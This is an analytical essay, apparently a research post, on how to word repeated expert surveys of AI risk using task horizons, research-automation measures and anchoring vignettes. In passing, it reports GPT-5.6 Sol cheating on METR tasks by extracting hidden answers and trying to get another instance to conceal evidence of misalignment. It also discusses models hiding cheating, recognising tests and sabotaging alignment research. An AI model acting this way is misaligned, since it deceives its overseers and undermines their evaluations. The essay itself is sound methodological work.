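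AI Impacts saw the same reversal in the 2022 medians and suggested that it could be noise, or that people could find a specific story more believable than a general one. Noise became less likely when the pattern returned in 2023 with at least 655 answers to each version. The second explanation is a good one, but "advanced AI systems" may also have made people picture more capable machines than "AI advances" did. The two versions differ in too many words to tell whether it did. A version about inability to control "future AI systems", without "advanced", would have isolated the effect of that word.

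### The median that doubled in 2024

In the 2024 wave, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A fairly small shift in answers could have doubled the median, because people like round numbers and few of them answer 7%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once half of respondents say 10% or more. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% across the three versions of the question, according to Portfolio. In 2023, the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the organisers asked.

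The explanations that couldn't account for the earlier rise are harder to rule out for a change this small. Suppose 46% of respondents had given an answer of at least 10% in 2023. Nonresponse could raise that share to 51% if the more worried researchers were just 1.2 times as likely to reply as the others, and the response rate did fall from 15% to 10%. If the standard deviation of the answers is about 25 percentage points and around 700 people answered the general question in 2024, sampling error alone could produce a difference of two points in the mean. The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the 2023 survey, so a change of venues isn't the cause.

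Answers to another question from the same wave suggest that a minority became more alarmed. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 9% of respondents chose "much slower", up from 5% in 2023. The share who wanted slower progress overall hardly changed, from 35% to 34%, while the share who wanted faster progress fell from 38% to 34%. These answers are relative to the "current speed", which may have changed between the two waves.

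The organisers could apply the diagnostic properly to this period. AI Impacts says that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered both the HLMI question and one version of the extinction question. An analyst can subtract each person's HLMI answer from their extinction answer and see whether the average gap changed in 2024. For the general version, the 2023 means imply a gap of about seven points. Some of this gap arises because the HLMI question makes respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, while the extinction question also counts severe disempowerment. Those differences are the same in every wave, so comparing the gaps should mostly cancel them out. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers for 2022 and 2023, along with open-source code for reanalysing the 2023 answers.

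If the gap stayed at seven points in 2024, most of the rise would probably come from a change in beliefs that affected both answers. A wider gap could mean that people now picture something different when they read "future AI advances". It could also mean that people who still consider extinction unlikely have become more worried about disempowerment. The analyst would therefore need to know which of the two outcomes respondents had in mind, as well as which system.

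## Fixing the system by the length of tasks it can do

A survey question can specify how capable a system is by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they would take a person. METR introduced this measure, the task horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because it is hard to know what an ordinary benchmark score means in practice. It suits surveys because most people have some idea of what a day's or a month's work is.

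### How METR measures a task horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be five. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

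The AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Systems usually pass short tasks more often than long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the success rate from the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. Neither horizon measures how long a system can run unattended, since AI agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would.

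METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### Why the question has to state a success rate

In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6.

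Suppose a survey asks about a system that "can do tasks that take a skilled person a working day". One respondent takes "can do" to mean succeeding half the time, and pictures a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours. Another takes it to mean succeeding 80% of the time. If β is 0.6, a system that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 8 ÷ (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 81 hours, so the second respondent is picturing a system with a horizon about ten times as long.

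METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, frontier models take about 14 months to advance from one respondent's system to the other's, which is also the interval between the last two AI Impacts waves. If respondents gradually became stricter about what "can do" means, their answers could shift as much as if the question had switched to a system from one wave later.

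The factor of ten is uncertain because it depends on the shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes were at their maximum, the factor would fall to about three, still a big difference between two readings of the same sentence.

An 80% success rate is a sensible choice because few people would say that an employee who fails half the time can do the job. A much higher rate would be difficult to connect to any data. A post for METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

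An exact rate also sets an upper limit on the system's capability, whereas "at least 80%" would set only a minimum, as the HLMI definition does. If β is 0.6, a system that completes exactly 80% of day-long tasks would complete about 39% of month-long ones, so it can't be vastly more capable than the question intends, at least at this kind of work.

### A question with three levels

An organiser could ask:

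"Imagine three AI systems that do software projects. Each has a computer with internet access and gets as much feedback as a manager would give a human professional. If it tries and follows the rules, each system can complete 80% of projects of the length given below, and a smaller share of longer ones.

- System A: one working day (8 hours)
- System B: one working month (167 hours)
- System C: one working year (2,000 hours)

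Each length is the time a skilled professional new to the project would have needed in 2025 without AI tools. Nobody could split these projects into separate, shorter jobs.

"A company trains each system with the best alignment methods published by the date of this survey and uses it for a year. How likely is each system to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in 2025 prices, by deliberately doing something its developers have forbidden?"

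The three answers are three points on a respondent's difficulty curve. Someone who answers 1%, 5% and 40% thinks most of the danger appears as tasks lengthen from a month to a year, while someone who answers 10%, 12% and 15% thinks task length makes little difference. Both could give the same answer to a single question about "advanced AI", for example if the first pictured something between systems B and C and the second pictured system B.

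The organisers should publish a separate series for each system. If the average for system B falls from 12% to 9% while the averages for A and C stay the same, respondents have become more optimistic about month-long systems in particular. The organisers could also legitimately combine the three with fixed weights, because they would then be setting the weights that respondents choose for themselves when the question is vague. The drift term would be zero as long as respondents pictured the systems described.

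Three points give only a rough curve. If the risk dips at a week and rises again by a month, the answers won't show the dip. Equal ratios of task length also aren't necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All three systems in the question are well above that flat region, but a month and a year are also longer than any task in METR's data at the time. An analyst who draws a straight line between the answers for B and C is therefore guessing at the values in between.

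Seeing all three systems together may also lead people to give rising numbers, because they may take the layout as a hint that longer means more dangerous. The organisers could avoid this by asking each respondent about one system, chosen at random, but the averages would be less precise. If 700 people answered and the standard deviation was 25 points, the standard error of each average would rise from about 0.9 points to 1.6. With only one answer from each person, the organisers also couldn't tell whether the average rises steeply because everyone sees a moderate increase in risk or because a few people see an enormous one. In a panel, showing everyone all three would probably be better, since any effect of the layout should be similar each time.

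### Why the question shouldn't cite a score

A shorter question could ask about "an AI system with a two-hour task horizon, as measured by METR". In December 2025, that phrase would have described Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR put at 122 minutes. But in January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 121 minutes. The same phrase would then have described o3, which came out about five months before Sonnet 4.5.

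The new tasks changed models' scores by different amounts. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the better task set worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is sensible for an organisation that measures AI systems, but it would introduce drift into any survey question that cited the score.

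A model's score can change even when the tasks don't. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A respondent who knew only the two scores would think the better results came from a weaker system.

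METR warns that its measurements on this task set are unreliable above about 16 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more. METR has human completion times for only five of those 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. On the same curve, System B in the model question would have a 50% horizon of about 1,700 hours, about 100 times METR's 16-hour limit.

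METR has changed its tasks again since then. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but they also make it risky to compare horizons from before and after the update.

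The trend in time horizons is steady, but the horizons themselves are much less stable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's author also considers the slope of the trend more important than any one model's horizon, but a capability anchor depends on the horizon itself. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would be the same, but "a two-hour horizon" would describe a different system.

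Describing the tasks avoids most of these problems, because "a project that would take a skilled professional a month" means the same thing however METR revises its curve. It also lets organisers ask about systems that nobody can measure yet. Respondents have less evidence to help them imagine those systems, though, and METR's author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because nobody has settled what such a horizon would mean.

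### When cheating counts as capability

An ideal capability anchor would be unrelated to alignment, since the survey is meant to measure alignment. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the task horizon does not meet this standard. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

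The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What "can do" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What the system achieves honestly in practice |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | What it achieves when it keeps to the rules |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | What it achieves by any means |

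METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable, but this makes the horizon depend on whether a system cheats as well as on what it can do. Suppose system X solves 80 of 100 day-long tasks and never cheats. System Y could solve 95 honestly, but it cheats on 15 of those. Both score 80%, even though Y is more capable and much less trustworthy.

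This matters even if the survey never mentions METR. If a question says only that a system "completes 80% of day-long projects", some respondents will picture a system that does the projects without cheating, and others will picture one that sometimes cheats. After a year of news about cheating models, more respondents may picture the second kind, so the system they have in mind can change even though the question states a capability level.

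An improvement in alignment can also look like an improvement in capability. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to stop cheating and changed nothing else, its standard score would probably rise. The score could also rise if the model got better at hiding its cheating. METR can't rule out that future models will do this, since OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

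The model question therefore refers to what a system can do "if it tries to and keeps to the rules". This resembles the middle row of the table, which is the hardest to measure because METR had no data on several informative long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts. But a survey can stipulate this ability instead of measuring it. Respondents then know how able the system is and have to judge for themselves how it will use that ability.

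Even this doesn't make the two completely independent. Some people will see the ability to work towards a user's goal for a year as a kind of alignment, so they might consider system C safer than system B. The survey should record that belief, because it concerns how risk changes with capability.

METR's findings also matter for choosing which failure to ask about. If the event were only a system breaking a rule and trying to hide it, many respondents could answer close to 100% for all three systems, because existing models already do this. The $1 billion threshold leaves more room for answers to differ. But the curve then partly measures how much harm a system could do, since a company might lose control of system A just as easily and suffer much less damage.

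### What else the question should fix

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for programming, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A "day-long system" could therefore mean one that can do a day of programming but gets stuck after a few minutes of clicking through menus, or a far more capable one that can do a day of any kind of work.

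Differences are also large within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of task, they succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In February, Opus 4.6 had already passed a 50% success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person a working day. So even with the success rate fixed at 50%, whether a system that could do day-long tasks existed in October depends on the choice of tasks.

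*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is probably because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may need far less time. The model question therefore specifies a newcomer.

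Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. It cites differences from real work that METR's researchers had acknowledged: computers can score all the tasks automatically, none involve working or competing with other agents, and few punish mistakes. This is a stronger objection to forecasts than to survey questions. A survey can also measure tasks by length but use realistic projects, as long as it describes the same projects in every wave. The organisers should give one example for each length, such as fixing an intermittent fault in an unfamiliar payroll program as the one-day project.

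It's easy to overlook how much feedback the system gets. METR's author asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager or one who works completely alone, and says there's no right answer because METR's tasks don't include conversations with people. In an alignment survey, feedback also determines how closely someone is watching the system. A respondent who pictures a weekly meeting with a manager has reason to give a lower risk estimate than one who pictures a system left alone for a year. The model question specifies the amount of feedback for both reasons.

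The survey question also needs to specify which tools the system can use, because a system that can only edit files in a closed environment has fewer ways to cause damage than one that can send emails and spend money. The phrase "a computer with internet access" may not be specific enough. An organiser who expects respondents to disagree about what it includes could add that the system can use the company's email but can't make payments without approval.

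Deception is harder to handle because it is partly an ability and partly a tendency. The question shouldn't state whether the system lies to its developers, because that would give away much of the answer. It could state how well the system can lie, but there is no agreed scale for that, so a phrase like "highly persuasive" would probably shift in meaning as much as "advanced" does.

Awareness of being tested is more clearly an ability, and it seems to be changing quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company as finding more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If the trend continues, respondents in a later wave may assume that even system A can recognise a test, whereas first-wave respondents assumed it couldn't. The later respondents would have good reason to give a higher risk, because developers can rely less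 on a test that the system recognises.

The organisers should add a sentence saying that each system can usually tell when its developers are testing it. This might alarm some respondents and raise the answers in every wave, which would make their level less informative. But the sentence would stay the same, so it should have less effect on the change between waves, which is what a repeated survey mainly measures.

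## Fixing the system by how much AI research it automates

Many arguments about alignment depend on when AI becomes able to do the research that builds its successor. Companies could then develop new models much faster, and people might understand less and less of how each one works. In the extreme case, known as an intelligence explosion, each system builds a better one more quickly than the last did, until the process no longer needs people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming.

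To get respondents to think about that point, a survey organiser could specify how much AI research the system automates, instead of how long its tasks are. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) notes that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, and that task horizons leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. A system might have a month-long horizon on tidy software projects and still be bad at such work.

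But "automates AI research" can mean several things, and the organisations that use the idea don't agree on one.

### What the definitions count

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked survey respondents when machines will be able to do an AI researcher's job. Respondents have to decide for themselves what the job includes, and the job has changed. A researcher in 2016 wrote most of her code by hand. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a growing number of OpenAI researchers now run four or more coding agents at once. If respondents define the job as whatever people still do, it would not count as automated even if machines could do everything a researcher did in 2016.

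The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will be able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has cut the task horizon he requires for this from three years to one. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach a one-year horizon about seven months before a three-year one. If the milestone is the ability to replace programmers, Kokotajlo has revised his estimate of the horizon it requires. But a survey that defined the milestone by his three-year horizon and then adopted his update would have started asking about a weaker system under the same name.

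OpenAI set itself two milestones. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in October 2025 that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026, and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or how much direction is allowed. OpenAI estimates that its agents finish only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, which fits its definition of an intern but probably not what many people would picture.

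Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

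Anthropic also considers how much AI speeds up its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

| Milestone or measure | What counts | Who decides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher's job (AI Impacts) | Machines can do the whole job | Each respondent | Nothing, because the survey sets no test |
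| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | AI can replace a company's programmers | The forecasters | The published task horizons behind the forecast |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | AI does well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with direction | OpenAI | The usage data that OpenAI publishes |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | AI is "a legitimate AI researcher" | OpenAI | Nothing until OpenAI sets a test |
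| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | The share of work at each level of automation | Anthropic | The scale, but not the work records |
| Doubling of research speed (Anthropic) | Speed compared with research without AI | Anthropic | Only what Anthropic discloses |

Outsiders can't easily replace the companies' own measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that they can't tell from public benchmarks how much AI is speeding up AI development. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study.

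Anthropic built its index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early check of this kind. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a reader with full access might still be unsure.

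Staff surveys don't solve the problem either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case on automated research. The case drew on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions in earlier research. An alignment survey shouldn't define its system as one that "doubles researchers' productivity" if researchers can't tell when that has happened.

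### A quarter of the work without a doubling in speed

Claude can lead 26% of the work without coming close to doubling the speed of research. Suppose the percentages refer to the time each part of the work would take without AI. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its original time, so research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into a textbook case of it when Claude began writing more of the code and human code review became the bottleneck.

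Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. Say that 26% of the work is at level 4 and goes ten times as fast, 10% is below level 3 and goes no faster, and the remaining 64% goes s times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/s + 0.10)

Research goes 1.8 times as fast if s is 1.5 and 2.2 times as fast if s is 2. The index would be the same in both cases, but only the second more than doubles the speed. The real calculation is more complicated, because some tasks run in parallel and researchers have to wait for computing power.

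This ambiguity could easily affect a survey or a policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners should revise their assumptions about longer timelines if AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if only work led by Claude counts, and far past it if collaboration counts. The share was zero if only full autonomy counts. OpenAI logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, so agents account for about three quarters of the total effort if it is measured in hours, although they rarely do any high-level planning.

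A percentage can also rise when AI hasn't become more capable. Suppose AI leads 20 of every 100 tasks at a company. Because those tasks have become cheap, staff request three times as many, while the number of other tasks stays at 80. AI now leads 60 of 140 tasks, or 43%, even though it can't do anything new. An index that gave each kind of task a fixed weight would avoid this.

The share also depends on company policy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its numbers would probably shift if companies coordinated to slow down. A company that banned agents from its training code for security reasons would have a lower share with the same model.

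For these reasons, a capability anchor should describe the work a system can do, not the share of work a company lets it do. Epoch AI's list is a useful source of examples because it includes specific tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and invites corrections, so the organisers should copy the tasks they need into the questionnaire instead of citing the latest version. They should also leave out tasks that only human researchers need. For example, an AI system may not have to write a memo summarising its results if it can share them with other systems another way.

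### What 25 researchers pictured

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about what they expected automated AI research to look like. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

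The interviewers asked about systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. The term they borrowed originally required a system to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, but they broadened the definition to avoid leading people towards a particular scenario. That makes sense in an interview, where the researcher can ask what someone has in mind. In a repeated survey, the broad definition would cause drift, because the coding tools of 2025 arguably met it already and each year's tools meet it more clearly.

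Most participants (seventeen) described the same general path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. Field and colleagues divide this path into research speed-up, collaboration and full automation. But the speeds participants mentioned don't separate the stages well. To illustrate the speed-up stage, the paper quotes a participant who expected tools to make his coding five times as fast. It then quotes him on the collaboration stage, where he expected to work three to five times as fast.

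They disagreed much more about what would come next. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating many ideas is easy. A respondent who thinks execution is what matters could consider AI research mostly automated while a colleague who thinks ideas are what matters believes automation of the important part hasn't begun.

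The milestones they suggested also describe very different systems. One professor chose a model that can write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Others proposed a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, a 40-hour task horizon, or an AI that invents a new training method and shows that it works on a large model. One researcher at a frontier company said a major milestone would be when people can no longer understand how the model works at all. He also thought the change would be gradual, which would make any single threshold somewhat arbitrary.

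Asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or companies, a forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk. Survey organisers have the same problem when they define advanced AI by a concrete capability. Everyone can picture 10,000 lines of correct code, but it isn't clear that anything important about alignment changes when AI can write them.

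The interviews are good evidence that experts picture different things, but weak evidence of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to classify the positions shown in their charts. One of their counts is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal or government use. According to the main text, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep them internal.

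If those participants are right, secrecy will make surveys harder to interpret. Academics would know only the public models, while company staff would use better ones every day. The two groups could read the same question but picture systems that differ more with each wave.

### Whether the system's help counts

A system that can do AI research can probably do some alignment research too. Respondents therefore have to decide whether to assume it helps with alignment, and even a question that describes the system perfectly can leave this open.

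Suppose respondents think the successor to such a system has a 30% risk of alignment failure if people use existing alignment methods, and a 15% risk if the first system helps improve those methods. In wave 1, 20% of respondents assume it helps, so the average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27%. In wave 2, after a year of news about AI doing alignment research, 80% assume it helps. The average falls to 18%, although everyone still pictures the same system and would give the same two estimates.

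The Next Web has already reported one such result, an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which AI agents working on an alignment problem closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. The result is impressive, but the agents had a bounded problem and a score to improve. Winsome Marketing notes that Anthropic acknowledged the findings didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people still decide what to research. Someone who remembers only the 97% might assume that AI will do most of the work of aligning its successor, while someone who thinks alignment research mainly needs good judgement about which results to trust might assume that AI will make little difference.

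Help could also make things worse. A system that isn't aligned could do bad research on purpose, and a company that trusts the results might be in more danger than one that never asked for help. Write m for the chance that the system sabotages the work without anyone noticing. If the successor's risk is 10% after honest help and 60% after sabotage, then

risk with help = (1 − m) × 10% + m × 60%

At m = 10%, the risk is 15% with help and 30% without it. At m = 40%, help makes no difference, and above that it increases the risk. If a scandal led respondents to raise m from 10% to 30%, their answer to a question that includes help would rise from 15% to 25%. If the question excluded help, their answer would stay at 30%.

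Honest but mistaken research could have a similar effect. If human review is already the bottleneck for code, reviewers may have even more trouble with alignment research, where a bad method can look successful until a company relies on it.

### A question in two versions

The organisers could start both versions with the same description:

"In 2025, leading AI companies employed researchers and engineers to build AI models. An AI system called R can do every task in that work about as well as those people did, without human help. A company uses R to build a successor, S. If S tries and follows the rules, it can complete 80% of AI research projects that would have taken ten skilled researchers a year in 2025 without AI tools."

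The version without help continues:

"The company prepares for a year, then trains S with the best alignment methods published by the date of this survey. It doesn't use R to improve those methods or to check S."

The version with help continues:

"The company takes a year to prepare. During that year, 30,000 copies of R do alignment research, starting from the best methods published by the date of this survey. The company then trains S with any new methods its staff approve, and uses R to help check S."

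Both end with the same question:

"The company uses S for a year. How likely is S to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in 2025 prices, by deliberately doing something its developers have forbidden?"

The question is about S because R can't help align itself before it exists. If respondents read only about "a system that automates AI research", some might answer about R and others about whatever R builds.

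The version without help excludes only help from R. Respondents consider all the alignment methods that exist at the time of the survey, including those developed with AI. Asking about methods that people had developed "without AI" would be a mistake, because AI already contributes to alignment research and nobody could say which methods qualified.

The question specifies the number of copies because one respondent might otherwise imagine a single assistant and another a workforce of millions. The number is realistic for a large company, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Like the question about task length, this one leaves respondents to judge whether the system is honest.

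Suppose the average answer without AI's help is 30% in both waves, but the average with it rises from 20% to 27%. Respondents' opinion of existing methods hasn't changed, but they expect less from AI's help.

The version without help describes a company that lets R design its next model but won't let it work on safety. Some respondents may find this so implausible that they assume some help anyway. The version with help is closer to what companies would probably do, so it is the better choice for organisers who have room for only one and want to know how dangerous respondents expect this stage to be. The version without help is better for judging whether today's alignment methods would be enough.

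Both versions also give the company a year to prepare, which removes one of the main reasons people worry about automated research. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A respondent might think that R's help would be enough if the company had a year, but that competition would leave it only a month. To measure this worry, the organisers could give a random group the version with help but with a month instead of a year, keeping the number of copies the same. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much respondents think the lost time matters.

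## Correcting answers with described example systems

The questions on task length and automated research replace "advanced AI" with a described system. Organisers can also keep the vague term and ask respondents to rate a few described systems alongside it. These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same examples on the same scale they use for "advanced AI", so differences in their ratings of the examples can reveal differences in how they use the scale.

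### How much say people have in government

The method comes from political science and health research. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents also answered the same question for five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Jane, in the middle, thinks voting for the opposition would be futile. Moses, who has the least, can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares.

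The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, one of the imaginary people in the survey. When King and colleagues compared people's answers about themselves with their answers about the imaginary people, the Mexican respondents ranked higher. The Chinese respondents had a lower standard for what counts as "a little" or "a lot" of say.

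Nobody can measure political influence directly, so the reversal is convincing mainly because it fits what we know about the two countries. Eyesight can be measured directly, which allows a stricter test. In surveys in China and Slovakia, people's raw answers about their own vision did not differ significantly between the countries. Both an eye chart and the corrected answers showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse.

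### From ratings to positions

The simplest correction discards the rating of the target (the thing the survey is about) and keeps only its position among the example cases. With J cases there are 2J + 1 positions, so two cases give five. If a respondent rates case A lower than case B, the positions are:

| Position | Rating of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below A |
| 2 | Equal to A |
| 3 | Between A and B |
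| 4 | Equal to B |
| 5 | Above B |

Suppose one person rates A, B and the target at 2, 4 and 3, and another rates them at 3, 5 and 4. The second person gives higher numbers throughout, but both place the target between A and B, which is position 3.

Ties lose information because someone who gives 4 to both cases and to the target could be in position 2, 3 or 4. King and colleagues also treat cases as tied when a respondent ranks them in an unexpected order. Ties are more common on short scales, so a scale from 0 to 10 would work better here than the five-point scale in the AI Impacts question on difficulty.

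King and colleagues also offer a statistical model, which assumes that each respondent has thresholds at which one answer changes to the next, such as from "little say" to "some say". These thresholds can vary with traits such as country, age and education, and the model estimates them from ratings of the example cases. If organisers record traits that predict the thresholds, they can ask only some respondents to rate the cases, or include the cases in only some waves.

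A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose a respondent turns a true level μ into the answer a + bμ, where a and b describe her personal use of the scale. If we set the level of case A to 0 and that of case B to 1, she rates A at a, B at a + b and the target at a + bμ. Writing z for her ratings of the cases and y for her rating of the target, we get

μ = (y − z_A) / (z_B − z_A)

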